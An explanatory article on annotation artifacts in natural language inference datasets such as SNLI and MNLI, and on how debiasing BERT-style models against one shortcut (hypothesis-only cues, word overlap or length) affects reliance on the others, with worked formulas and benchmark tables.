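# Debiasing natural language inference models against one artifact, and what happens to the others

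## Natural language inference, its artifacts and the tests that expose them

In natural language inference (NLI), a system reads a premise and a hypothesis and picks one of three labels: entailment if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral if it could be either. The premise "Two dogs are running through a field" entails "There are animals outdoors". It contradicts "The pets are sitting on a couch", because the dogs cannot run and sit at once. "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" is neutral, because the dogs may or may not be puppies chasing a stick.

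Researchers adopted the task as a benchmark of language understanding because solving it should require little beyond understanding what sentences mean. Models soon scored well on it, partly by using shortcuts. The large training sets contain artifacts, accidental regularities that predict the label without the reasoning the task is meant to test. For instance, hypotheses containing the word "not" are contradictions more often than they should be. The feature that carries an artifact, here the word "not", is its cue. From 2019 on, researchers proposed many debiasing methods, changes to training that should stop a model from relying on an artifact. Most of these methods target one artifact at a time, but the training sets contain several. The effect on the others has to be measured, and it depends a good deal on where the artifacts came from and how the tests for them work.

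### How crowd workers wrote the data

Most of the experiments use two training sets. One is the Stanford NLI corpus (SNLI), which Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015) introduced in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*. It has 570,152 sentence pairs whose premises are photo captions. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, saw a caption without its photo and wrote three new ones, one definitely true of the photo, one that might be true and one definitely false. The dogs in the field were the worked example in the instructions. Since each worker wrote a sentence for every label, the labels are almost evenly balanced, and a system that always gives the same answer is right about a third of the time.

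Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) built the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI) the same way, but with more varied premises. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* describes its 433,000 pairs, whose premises come from ten genres, including fiction, telephone conversations, government documents and travel guides. Both corpora are still used with newer models, and *Lost in Inference* (2024) evaluated large language models on them.

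The labels are mostly sound. Bowman and colleagues asked four more workers to label each pair in about a tenth of SNLI, and at least three of the five labels agreed in 98% of cases. The artifacts come from the sentences people write when they must repeatedly produce an entailment, a neutral sentence and a contradiction.

In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) traced the workers' habits by computing the pointwise mutual information between every word and label, log [p(word, label) / (p(word) · p(label))], which is high when a word appears with a label more often than it would if the two were independent. Entailed hypotheses often use generic words such as "animal", "instrument" and "outdoors", which a worker gets by generalising from "dog", "guitar" or "beach". Neutral ones add something plausible that the premise does not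 mention, often a modifier ("tall", "sad") or a reason introduced by "because". Contradictions often contain "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing", as well as "sleeping", which contradicts nearly any activity in a photo, and "cat", presumably because so many of the photos show dogs. Some of these patterns may come from the instructions, since the worked example turned dogs into animals outdoors and gave the puppies a purpose, and workers seem to have copied both changes. Even the words most strongly associated with a label are infrequent, so no single word reveals the label of many hypotheses.

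### What a model can learn from these habits

All these word choices create a hypothesis-only artifact, which lets a model predict the label from the hypothesis without seeing the premise. The natural way to check for it is to train a classifier on hypotheses alone.

Most of the evidence on debiasing NLI models dates from roughly 2019 to 2023 and concerns BERT (Devlin et al., 2018) or its close relatives, which are far smaller than current language models. BERT, a neural network released by Google, first learns from unlabelled text by filling in hidden words and then trains further on labelled examples of a single task.

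In the experiments of *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019), BERT reached 61.8% accuracy on SNLI and 52.5% on MNLI from the hypothesis alone. Always choosing the most common label gives 34.2% and 35.4%. Even a simpler model can find the cues. Gururangan and colleagues had already reached 67.0% and 53.9% with fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that looks at single words and pairs of neighbouring words. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) tested a hypothesis-only model on ten NLI datasets, and it beat the most-common-label baseline on six of them, by the count in *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019).

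Hypothesis length also helps predict the label. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine tokens (words and punctuation marks), while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer. Half of the hypotheses with at least twelve tokens are neutral. The cue is weaker in MNLI, where premises come from many genres. In *An Empirical Study on Model-agnostic Debiasing Strategies for Robust Natural Language Inference*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020) trained a classifier only on the lengths of the two sentences. It scored 41.3% on MNLI, about six points above the baseline.

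Gururangan and colleagues suspect that workers wrote many of the short entailed hypotheses by deleting words from the premise. This would also create an overlap artifact, in which pairs that share most of their words tend to be labeled entailment. Consistent with this, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise in 8.8% of SNLI's entailed pairs, compared with 0.2% of neutral and contradictory pairs.

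In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) found 2,158 MNLI training pairs that support the rule "if all the hypothesis words are in the premise, answer entailment" and 261 that contradict it. The rule in this strict form applies to well under 1% of the 392,702 training pairs, but it is right in about nine out of ten of those. The exceptions may not teach a model much. In 133 of the 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" followed by "I care". McCoy and colleagues point out that a model could account for these by learning a second shortcut, that a negation only in the premise means contradiction, while keeping the first.

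### The challenge sets

An ordinary test set cannot reveal any of this, because its pairs come from the same workers and carry the same artifacts. Researchers therefore built challenge sets, which are tests where a particular cue is misleading or unhelpful.

The hard sets are the simplest of these tests. Gururangan and colleagues ran their hypothesis-only fastText classifier on the SNLI and MNLI test sets and made the hard sets from the examples it got wrong. That classifier therefore scores zero on them, as would a model that relied on exactly the same cues, while random guessing among the three labels scores about 33%. Strong models from 2018 scored well above chance on the hard examples but much lower than on the easy ones. DIIN, the best of the three models the paper tried, scored 93.4% on the easy part of SNLI and 72.7% on the hard part. BERT later narrowed the gap. *Mind the Trade-off*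 (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) reports that BERT without debiasing scored 84.6% on the MNLI test set and 76.8% on its hard part.

A hard set still contains artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues note that removing all the contradictions containing "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, which creates a new artifact: "no" becomes evidence against contradiction. The classifier used to select the hard examples was also given only hypotheses, so the selection did not target word overlap with the premises. *HypoNLI* (2020) instead built easy and hard subsets from explicit lists of label-linked patterns in the hypotheses.

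HANS, the challenge set of McCoy and colleagues, tests overlap. It contains 30,000 pairs, all generated from templates, and in every one of them the hypothesis uses only words from the premise. It covers three faulty rules, each a special case of the one before:

- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. The rule fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
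- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete phrase in its grammatical structure. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

Each rule has five templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one, with 1,000 pairs per template. HANS uses two labels, entailment and non-entailment, because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for these sentences. A model's "neutral" and "contradiction" answers both count as non-entailment. Random guessing and always answering "entailment" both score 50%, so accuracy on each label is more informative than overall accuracy. The BERT model of McCoy and colleagues averaged about 98% on the entailed templates and about 12% on the others.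 It got every pair wrong when the subject and object swapped places ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"). People also found the sentences somewhat tricky, with Mechanical Turk workers averaging 76% and linguists 97%. But the workers made about as many errors on one label as on the other, which suggests that they were not following the overlap rule.

A third family, the stress tests, alters existing pairs. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) added a phrase that is always true to every pair in the MNLI development set. Such a phrase does not change what a sentence entails, so the original label still holds. For the negation test they added "and false is not true" to the hypothesis, which introduces the word "not". For the overlap test they added "and true is true" to the hypothesis, and for the length test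 they added the same phrase five times to the premise. All three tests keep the three labels, so random guessing scores 33%. The best sentence-encoding model at the time fell from 74.2% on the unaltered pairs to 39.5% on the negation test, 47.2% on the overlap test and 48.2% on the length test.

These drops are harder to interpret than those on HANS. As McCoy and colleagues point out, the overlap test *lowers* the overlap between the sentences, because the added words are usually missing from the premise, whereas HANS has complete overlap. A model can therefore improve on one and fail on the other, even though both are described as testing overlap. He and colleagues add that the odd phrases may disturb a model in ways unrelated to the cue, and their figures support this. They scored BERT on the negation test label by label with F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that combines how many of a label's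 pairs the model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. Entailment got 2.4, contradiction 81.1 and neutral 56.5. If BERT had taken the added "not" as a sign of contradiction, the misjudged entailments would have been labeled contradiction and lowered that label's score. The numbers fit better if most of them were labeled neutral.

### Matched and unmatched tests

When a researcher debiases a model against the overlap artifact, HANS is a matched test, meaning a challenge set for the artifact the researcher treated. The hard sets are unmatched tests because they target a different artifact. (This distinction is unrelated to MNLI's own "matched" and "mismatched" test sets, which are named for whether their genres also occur in the training data.) A paper that reports only the matched test shows whether the method worked on its target artifact, but not how it affected anything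 else.

The possible combinations form a grid, with the artifact treated in the rows and the artifact tested in the columns:

| Artifact treated | Tested on hypothesis-only cues (hard sets, negation stress test) | Tested on overlap (HANS) | Tested on length (length stress test) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis-only | matched | | |
| Overlap | | matched | |
| Length | | | matched |

Blank cells have no match. The overlap stress test has no column because it changes overlap in the opposite direction from HANS. The length column leaves little room for improvement because the untreated BERT of Liu and colleagues scored 82.2% on the length stress test, against 83.5% on ordinary MNLI pairs.

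The grid's rows and columns are also not fully separate. A hypothesis-only classifier can use the length of a hypothesis, which is visible without the premise, so a method that treats hypothesis-only cues also treats some of the length artifact. Deleting words from a premise gives a hypothesis that is short and overlaps fully with the premise. Some of the apparent benefit to an untreated artifact may come from such shared cues.

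Each blank cell can record a gain, no change or a loss, depending on whether the debiased model scores higher, about the same or lower on the unmatched test than the same model trained on the same data without debiasing. How large a difference must be to count depends on how much scores vary between training runs. One would hope for a gain if a model that loses one shortcut has to rely on what the sentences mean. A loss is just as easy to imagine, because the untreated cues still predict the training labels as well as before. Utama and colleagues raise this worry when they ask whether debiasing methods improve understanding or are "simply biasing models to other directions". Yet a loss does not prove that the model now relies more on some other cue. Many debiasing methods reduce the influence of easy examples, and a model that learns less from those may simply be worse at the task.

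## How training against one named artifact works and what it leaves in place

Most methods that target a named artifact change how much a model learns from each training example. A researcher picks the cue the model should stop using, measures how well that cue alone predicts each example's label, and reduces the influence of the examples where it predicts well. This procedure doesn't control how the model solves the examples that still count, so if another cue solves them, the model can learn that cue instead. Simple arithmetic shows when training encourages this.

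### The bias-only model

A bias-only model, a classifier restricted to the cue, measures how strongly the cue predicts each label. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) first train this classifier on the ordinary training set and then freeze it. For every training example, it outputs a probability for each label. The main model, which gets the full sentence pair, then trains under a loss that takes these probabilities into account. Only the main model is used at test time.

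He and colleagues published nearly the same method that year, as did Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019) in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*. Their version trains the main model and the bias-only model together. It stops the bias-only model's loss from changing any component the two models share, because the main model could otherwise pick up the cue through that component.

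The input to the bias-only model determines which artifact the training treats. Against hypothesis-only cues, the input is simply the hypothesis. Against overlap, Clark and colleagues used a linear classifier with five features:

- whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise
- whether all its words occur in the premise
- what percentage of them do
- the average distance between words and their nearest counterparts in the other sentence, measured on word vectors
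- the largest of those distances

They also forced the classifier to give neutral and contradiction the same probability, so it only distinguishes entailment from non-entailment. This classifier has no feature for the word "nobody", and a hypothesis-only classifier can't compare the hypothesis with the premise because it receives only the hypothesis.

The same limit applies outside NLI. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) studies reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems, in a setting that combines text and images. Its method reweights the training data using a model that receives only the text. Correcting for a different shortcut requires a different limited model, such as one that receives only the image.

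Giving the bias-only model more features can cover more artifacts, but features that carry a cue often carry real information too. He and colleagues tried a bias-only model that sees all the words of both sentences without their order. Unordered words don't determine a sentence's exact meaning, but they narrow it down, so some of the model's correct answers come from real information. Debiasing against it lowered BERT's accuracy on MNLI from 84.5% to 82.1%. Decomposable Attention, an older model that also ignores word order, fell from 72.2% to 56.3%, presumably because it had little else to learn from.

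Some other approaches use a weak model instead of chosen features, so nobody has to name the cue. Others try to erase the cue from the main model's internal representations.

### Reweighting

The simplest way to use the bias-only model is to give each training example a weight. Let y be the correct label, b(y) the probability that the bias-only model gives it, and p(y) the probability that the main model gives it. Ordinary training minimises −log p(y), which is zero when the model is certain of the correct label and grows as p(y) falls. Reweighting multiplies this loss by one minus the bias-only model's probability:

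loss = (1 − b(y)) × (−log p(y))

If the hypothesis-only model assigns contradiction a probability of 0.9 for a contradictory pair whose hypothesis contains "nobody", the pair gets a weight of 0.1. A pair whose correct label gets a probability of only 0.2 has a weight of 0.8 and counts eight times as much. Liu and colleagues divide the loss of each training batch by the sum of its weights, so only the relative sizes of the weights matter.

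The number of examples that lose most of their weight depends on the dataset. Utama and colleagues report that a bias-only model for overlap assigns the correct label a probability above 0.8 on only 12% of MNLI's training pairs. The share is 53% on a dataset of Quora question pairs, where the task is to spot duplicates.

Reweighting works less well when a cue rules out a label instead of pointing to one. Clark and colleagues planted such a cue in MNLI by adding to each hypothesis a token that named the correct label only 3% of the time. An accurate bias-only model gives the named label a probability of 0.03 and each of the other two 0.485, so 97% of examples get a weight of about 0.52 and the other 3% get 0.97. After weighting, the named label is correct in about 5.5% of cases, still far from the 33% at which the token would carry no information. Consistent with this, on a test set with random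 tokens, the model without debiasing scored 68.1%, reweighting 70.4% and the product of experts 77.3%.

### The product of experts and residual fitting

The product of experts changes the prediction inside the loss instead of the weight outside it. The general idea predates its use in debiasing: *Discovering Multiple Constraints that are Frequently Approximately Satisfied* (2013) defines a product of experts as the normalised product of the distributions that several separate models generate. In debiasing there are two experts, the bias-only model and the main model. For each label k, their probabilities are multiplied and then rescaled to sum to one:

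q(k) = p(k) · b(k) / Σⱼ p(j) · b(j)

Training minimises −log q(y) and updates only the main model. If the bias-only model already gives the correct label a high probability, the product is nearly right without the main model's contribution, so training does little to teach the main model the same cue.

He and colleagues arrive at the same loss by a different route, which they call residual fitting. A classifier computes a score for every label, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating and normalising them. Residual fitting adds the two models' scores before this step. Since adding exponents multiplies the results, the outcome is again the normalised product. The name comes from regression, where a second model is fitted to whatever the first leaves unexplained. He and colleagues also rewrite the loss in a form that shows what it penalises:

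loss = −log p(y) + log Σₖ p(k) · b(k) + a constant

The first term is the ordinary loss. The second is large when both models favour the same labels, so it penalises the main model for agreeing with the bias-only model. When the label they both favour is correct, this penalty nearly cancels the training signal from the ordinary loss.

To see how much each example teaches, one can look at the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model. In ordinary training, the upward push on the correct label's score is 1 − p(y). Under the product of experts it is 1 − q(y). Consider a task with two labels and an example where the main model currently gives the correct one 0.6. Ordinary training pushes with a strength of 0.40. If the bias-only model gives the correct label 0.9, the product is

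q(y) = (0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.54 / 0.58 ≈ 0.931

and the push falls to 0.07. If the bias-only model is uniform, giving each label 0.5, its probabilities cancel out of the fraction. The product is 0.6 and the push stays at 0.40.

He et al. and Karimi Mahabadi et al. derive both cases in general form. The gradient is zero when the bias-only model is certain of the correct label, and it equals the ordinary gradient when the bias-only model gives every label the same probability.

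Suppose the bias-only model is given only hypotheses, and a training pair labelled entailment has heavy word overlap and a hypothesis with no words that give away the label. The bias-only model's prediction for this pair is close to uniform, so the main model gets the full ordinary training update towards entailment. That update strengthens any feature that helps predict entailment, including overlap, and the method does nothing to discourage the overlap cue here.

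Training against one artifact can also strengthen another. If the hypothesis contains a misleading word and the bias-only model gives the correct label only 0.1, the normalized product is 0.06 / 0.42, or about 0.14, and the push toward that label rises to 0.86. If overlap points to the correct label on that pair, training reinforces the overlap cue more than twice as strongly as usual.

### Debiased focal loss and confidence regularisation

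Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also propose debiased focal loss, which makes the weights of reweighting steeper:

loss = (1 − b(y))^γ × (−log p(y))

With γ = 0 this is ordinary training, and with γ = 1 it is the reweighting of Clark and colleagues. The default is γ = 2, which gives an example with b(y) = 0.9 a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1. Applied to the two-label example, where the main model gives the correct label 0.6, the methods produce these pushes:

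| Method | b(y) = 0.9 (cue right) | b(y) = 0.5 (no cue) | b(y) = 0.1 (cue wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Reweighting | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| Product of experts | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.004 | 0.10 | 0.32 |

The numbers are most comparable within a row, because multiplying a whole row by a constant mostly changes the speed of training. In every row but the first, examples where the cue is wrong count for more than examples where it is right, by a factor of nine with reweighting, about twelve with the product and 81 with debiased focal loss. None of the formulas contains a term for any other cue.

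Steep weights can sharply reduce accuracy on the full test set. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained InferSent, a sentence encoder older than BERT, on SNLI with debiased focal loss against hypothesis-only cues. Its accuracy rose from 68.9% to 73.1% on the hard set but fell from 84.2% to 73.5% on the full test set. BERT lost only about one point on the full test set. Clark and colleagues suspect that methods of this kind effectively shrink the training set, because the main model no longer has to solve the examples that the bias-only model handles. They would prefer to make the main model solve those examples without using the bias, but suspect that this requires control over how it solves each one.

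Reweighting is sometimes called product of experts. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) weights each SNLI example by roughly 1/c^1.5, where c is the highest probability that a hypothesis-only model gives to any label, and does not multiply predictions. The drawback of this weight, compared with 1 − b(y), is that it ignores which label is correct. An entailed pair with "nobody" in the hypothesis therefore loses as much weight as a contradictory one, although the entailed pair is the one that would teach the model not to trust the word. The trained model, a small relative of BERT, agreed with the hypothesis-only model on 45.0% of examples, down from 49.9%, and accuracy barely changed (89.1% against 89.3%). The paper's comparison of weighting strengths is a simulation, so the paper is weak evidence for the method, but it does show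 that people still use the approach.

Confidence regularisation, the method of Utama and colleagues, keeps every example at full weight and changes the target instead. They first train a teacher, a model identical to the main model, in the ordinary way. Let t(k) be the teacher's probability for label k. The bias-only model's probability for the correct label then determines how far to flatten the teacher's answer:

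s(k) = t(k)^(1 − b(y)) / Σⱼ t(j)^(1 − b(y))

The main model learns to reproduce these softened probabilities by minimising −Σₖ s(k) · log p(k). When b(y) is near zero, the target stays close to the teacher's original probabilities, and as b(y) approaches one, the target approaches a uniform distribution.

Suppose there are two labels and the teacher gives the correct one a probability of 0.95. The target becomes 0.57 when b(y) is 0.9, 0.81 when it is 0.5 and 0.93 when it is 0.1. A main model that gives the correct label 0.6 is therefore trained to lower that probability slightly in the first case and raise it in the other two. It still learns which label is correct, but it is trained not to be confident on pairs that can be solved from the cue alone. Lowering the target lets the method keep these examples instead of discarding them, and Utama and colleagues found almost no loss of accuracy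 on MNLI.

The main model can still learn an untreated cue, because its teacher was trained in the ordinary way. If the bias-only model gets only hypotheses and the teacher is confident about a high-overlap pair because of the overlap, the main model learns to copy much of that confidence.

Part of the method's benefit is unrelated to the named cue. When Utama and colleagues trained BERT against the overlap cue, its accuracy on HANS rose from 61.1% to 69.1%. Training it to copy the teacher's predictions without softening them, which uses no information about overlap, raised accuracy to 64.4%. A gain on an unmatched test may likewise come from a change to the training that is generally helpful.

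### What happens to a second cue

What happens to an untreated cue depends on how often it predicts the correct label among the training examples that gain weight. A small invented dataset illustrates this.

A toy dataset has 100 examples, two equally common labels and two cues, H (a feature of the hypothesis) and O (overlap between premise and hypothesis). Each cue points to one label in every example and is right in 80 of them, equally often for both labels. A bias-only model with only H as input assigns a probability of 0.8 to the label H points to. Reweighting by one minus the probability of the correct label gives a weight of 0.2 to each of the 80 examples where H is right and 0.8 to each of the 20 where it is wrong. Both groups then have a total weight of 16, so H is right half the time by weight and no longer predicts the label.

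What has happened to O depends on how the two cues go together:

| How the cues go together | O right where H is right | O right where H is wrong | O right before | O right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent given the label | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| O makes up for H's errors | 75% | 100% | 80% | 87.5% |
| O tends to fail with H | 90% | 40% | 80% | 65% |

The last column is the average of the second and third because the two groups now have equal weight. Before treatment, the group where H is right had four times the weight of the other. So the same method, applied to equally strong cues, can leave the other artifact unchanged, strengthen it or weaken it.

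Debiasing a model against hypothesis-only cues could plausibly strengthen or weaken its reliance on word overlap, depending on how crowd workers wrote the hypotheses. A worker who contradicts a premise by inserting "not" creates a pair whose label the hypothesis cue predicts correctly and overlap predicts incorrectly. Debiasing gives this pair less weight, so the model has less evidence against the overlap rule and relies on it more. When a worker instead writes an entailment by deleting words from the premise, the hypothesis's short length and its overlap with the premise both predict the label correctly, so giving the pair less weight weakens the model's reliance on overlap. Which effect is larger in MNLI depends on how common the two habits are and how strongly the bias-only model responds to each.

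In this example, the product of experts gives the same ideal result as reweighting. Xiong, Chen and colleagues (2021) show in *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* that the best possible main model under the product of experts gives each label a probability proportional to P(k | x) / b(k), where P(k | x) is the label's true probability given the whole input x in the training data. Weighting examples by 1/b(y) has the same solution. With only two labels, 1 − b(y) is the probability of the other label, which for any given input is proportional to 1/b(y), so weighting by 1 − b(y) also has this solution. With three labels, reweighting and the product of experts differ, as in the earlier example of the token that rules out a label.

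### The independence assumption

The formal case for the product of experts and residual fitting splits every input into biased features, h, and the remaining features, g. It assumes that h and g are independent given the label, meaning that once the label is known, the biased features give no further information about the others. Clark and colleagues derive the method from this assumption in three steps.

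1. By Bayes' rule, P(y | h, g) is proportional to P(y | g) · P(h | y, g).
2. By the independence assumption, P(h | y, g) equals P(h | y).
3. By Bayes' rule again, P(h | y) is proportional to P(y | h) / P(y).

Put together, these give

P(y | x) ∝ P(y | g) · P(y | h) / P(y)

The labels in SNLI and MNLI are nearly balanced, so P(y) is almost constant and can be dropped. Training fits the product of the two models to the left-hand side. If the bias-only model correctly estimates P(y | h), the main model has to learn P(y | g), the unbiased predictor the researcher wants. *General Greedy De-bias Learning* (2021) writes the same step in logarithms, subtracting the biased prediction from the full one.

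Two definitions of g can conflict when a dataset has a second artifact. Clark and colleagues define g as all the information in the example except the named bias, while He and colleagues define it as the part whose relation to the label stays the same on new data. These can describe the same thing if the dataset has only one artifact. If it has two and the researcher names only the hypothesis-only one, overlap is part of g under the first definition but not the second, because its relation to the label changes on a test like HANS.

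So even if independence holds, P(y | g) still uses overlap to predict the label. The method works as derived but does not weaken the overlap cue, as in the first row of the table. He and colleagues acknowledge that the features given to the bias-only model need not capture every bias. A second bias-only model can remove overlap from g, but then more features have to be independent of one another.

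Independence may well fail, because a single writing habit, such as deleting words, affects both the hypothesis and its overlap with the premise. Dividing by b(k) then increases or reduces the predictive power of overlap, as in the other two rows, so it no longer isolates the contribution of g.

To test a case that violates the assumption, Clark and colleagues added two artificial tokens to each hypothesis in MNLI. In 80% of the training examples, the first token indicated the correct label 90% of the time and the last token was "0". In the other 20%, the first token was random and the last was "1". The bias-only model received only the first token, so it could not distinguish the examples where that token was random. The main model could, because it also received the last token.

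On examples ending in "1", the main model trained with the product gave the label named by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, where an unbiased model would give 33%. It had learned to lower that label's probability to offset the bias-only model's mistake. The bias-only model is not used at test time, so this correction becomes an error. Accuracy with random first tokens was 71.9%, above the 63.2% without debiasing but below the 78.9% for a model trained on random tokens. The final token could cause this error without predicting the label, because it indicated when the first token was reliable.

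Clark and colleagues' remedy, the learned mixin, raises b(k) to a power that the main model computes for each example. A power of zero switches the bias-only model off. In this experiment the power was practically zero where the first token was random and about 1.9 elsewhere, and accuracy rose to 75.8%. But the main model can also set the power to zero everywhere and go back to learning the cue, which sometimes happened on other datasets. A penalty prevents this, though Clark and colleagues had to choose its strength on the test sets. The learned mixin also corrects only for how reliable the named cue is, and has no term that discourages the main model from using a second cue to predict the label.

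The derivation also requires the bias-only model's probabilities to be accurate. Xiong and colleagues prove, for two balanced labels, that once the bias-only model's error exceeds a threshold, the debiased model gets worse as the error grows. An overconfident bias-only model can even reverse a correct answer. If the true probability of a label is 0.8 and the bias-only model gives it 0.9, the ideal main model scores that label 0.8/0.9 and the other 0.2/0.1, so it predicts the other label.

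In the invented dataset, the same overconfidence makes the side effects larger. With 0.9 in place of 0.8, the examples where H is right have a total weight of 8 and the others 18. H is now right only 31% of the time, so it has become a cue for the opposite label. In the case where O gained, it is now right 92% of the time instead of 87.5%, and in the case where it lost, 55% instead of 65%. Xiong and colleagues found that the hand-built bias-only model for overlap on MNLI gives inaccurate probabilities, and they recommend recalibrating it before training the main model.

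## Benchmark comparisons of models debiased for one artifact and tested on another

Utama and colleagues debiased one group of BERT models against word overlap and another against hypothesis-only cues. On HANS, every model in the first group beat BERT without debiasing, by 3.8 to 8.1 points. On the MNLI hard set, every model in the second group beat it, by 1.5 to 3.0 points. The researchers did not test either group on the other's benchmark, so each may have become better or worse there.

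Three other studies, all from 2019 or 2020, trained BERT on MNLI and tested debiased models on artifacts they had not been debiased against. All three found that debiasing against overlap improves performance on HANS, but they disagree about how debiasing against hypothesis-only cues affects HANS performance. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found a small loss, Liu and colleagues little or no change, and He and colleagues a large gain.

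### Designs and scores

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues used both the product of experts and debiased focal loss against each artifact. Their bias-only model for hypothesis-only cues is a small classifier. The bias-only model for overlap takes a feature for each of the three HANS rules, the share of overlapping words, and several measures of similarity between BERT's representations of the two sentences.

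For the hypothesis-only test, they built their own hard set with the method of Gururangan and colleagues. Its pairs come from the MNLI development set whose genres do not occur in the training data. The scores are accuracies in percent, with the change from untreated BERT in brackets:

| Treatment | MNLI | MNLI hard set | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 77.6 | 61.9 |
| Hypothesis-only, product of experts | 84.9 | 79.2 (+1.7) | 60.4 (−1.5) |
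| Hypothesis-only, debiased focal loss | 84.9 | 78.9 (+1.4) | 60.6 (−1.2) |
| Overlap, product of experts | 84.6 | 77.9 (+0.4) | 66.3 (+4.4) |
| Overlap, debiased focal loss | 84.3 | 77.7 (+0.1) | 69.3 (+7.4) |

Accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs stayed within about 0.3 points of the baseline, so a general loss of ability does not explain the lower HANS scores.

Liu and colleagues debiased models against overlap, hypothesis-only cues and sentence length separately, using both reweighting and the product of experts for each, and ran all six models on seven challenge tests. For overlap, they reused the bias-only model of Clark and colleagues. For hypothesis-only cues, they trained RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, on hypotheses alone, and it reached 60.4% on MNLI. The bias-only model for length takes as input the two sentence lengths, their mean and their difference.

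Besides HANS and the length stress test, they used these tests:

- **SNLI hard set:** about 3,200 pairs. The models trained on MNLI, so this test also involves a change of dataset.
- **Surface patterns:** about 370 MNLI pairs from HypoNLI in which a pattern in the hypothesis points to the wrong label.
- **Misleading words:** about 650 pairs that mislead a simple classifier, which looks at single words and at pairs made of one word from each sentence.
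- **Word relations:** pairs that depend on recognising relations such as that between a word and its antonym.
- **Swapped sentences:** MNLI pairs with premise and hypothesis exchanged. A contradiction should remain one, and no other pair should become one.

The scores are again accuracies in percent, each the median of three training runs:

| Test | Untreated | Overlap, reweighting | Overlap, product | Hypothesis-only, reweighting | Hypothesis-only, product | Length, reweighting | Length, product |
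|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI hard set | 72.2 | 70.9 | 71.4 | 72.6 | 71.8 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| Surface patterns | 73.9 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 75.2 | 73.3 |
| HANS | 63.8 | 69.2 | 71.0 | 65.7 | 63.8 | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| Misleading words | 65.4 | 64.8 | 64.2 | 67.1 | 68.9 | 64.9 | 66.9 |
| Word relations | 85.6 | 87.0 | 87.8 | 86.0 | 85.0 | 85.7 | 85.5 |
| Swapped sentences | 82.6 | 81.8 | 81.7 | 82.0 | 82.3 | 81.3 | 83.7 |
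| Length stress test | 82.2 | 82.3 | 81.7 | 81.6 | 81.1 | 82.6 | 82.7 |
| MNLI | 83.5 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 84.3 | 83.3 | 80.3 | 80.9 |

He and colleagues applied residual fitting, which has the same loss as the product of experts, to BERT and two weaker models. One is Decomposable Attention, which ignores word order. The other, ESIM, reads both sentences with a recurrent network and does take order into account. Each of the three was trained against each of three bias-only models:

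- **Hypothesis-only:** a BERT classifier that sees only the hypothesis.
- **Bag of words:** a classifier that sees the words of both sentences without their order.
- **Handcrafted:** a classifier that sees which hypothesis words occur in the premise and which do not, how similar the two sets of words are, whether "not" or "n't" appears, and how much the sentences differ in length.

The handcrafted model is the one meant for overlap, but it also covers negation and length, so it does not isolate a single artifact.

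### Treating hypothesis-only cues and testing on HANS

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found losses of 1.5 and 1.2 points on HANS, both smaller than the standard deviation of 1.9 points across four runs of their model without debiasing. Liu and colleagues found no change with the product of experts and a gain of 1.9 points with reweighting.

The results of Liu and colleagues provide little evidence about side effects, because their treatment barely worked on its own target. The product of experts against hypothesis-only cues scored 0.4 points below the baseline on the SNLI hard set and 0.9 points below it on the surface patterns, although they claim in their summary that every treatment improved its matched tests. Reweighting gained 0.4 and 0.8 points on the same tests. The clearest benefit was the product's 3.5-point gain on the misleading words. This is partly a matched test, since the classifier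 that selected those pairs also used the words of the hypothesis.

The bias-only model may be the cause. A large network such as RoBERTa can fit its training examples very closely, which would make its probabilities on them too confident. Xiong and colleagues warn about this kind of error.

He and colleagues report a very different result. They scored each of the three HANS rules separately, using F1 for each label. A model that always answers "entailment" gets an F1 of 66.7 for entailment and 0 for non-entailment. Their untreated models came close to this. The non-entailment scores were:

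| Main model | Bias-only model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | none | 7.8 | 0.4 | 11.9 |
| BERT | hypothesis-only | 79.8 | 23.7 | 40.8 |
| BERT | bag of words | 75.2 | 29.5 | 40.3 |
| BERT | handcrafted | 70.9 | 41.2 | 61.0 |
| ESIM | none | 3.2 | 4.6 | 2.8 |
| ESIM | hypothesis-only | 10.5 | 16.3 | 29.3 |
| Decomposable Attention | none | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
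| Decomposable Attention | hypothesis-only | 1.7 | 5.5 | 8.4 |

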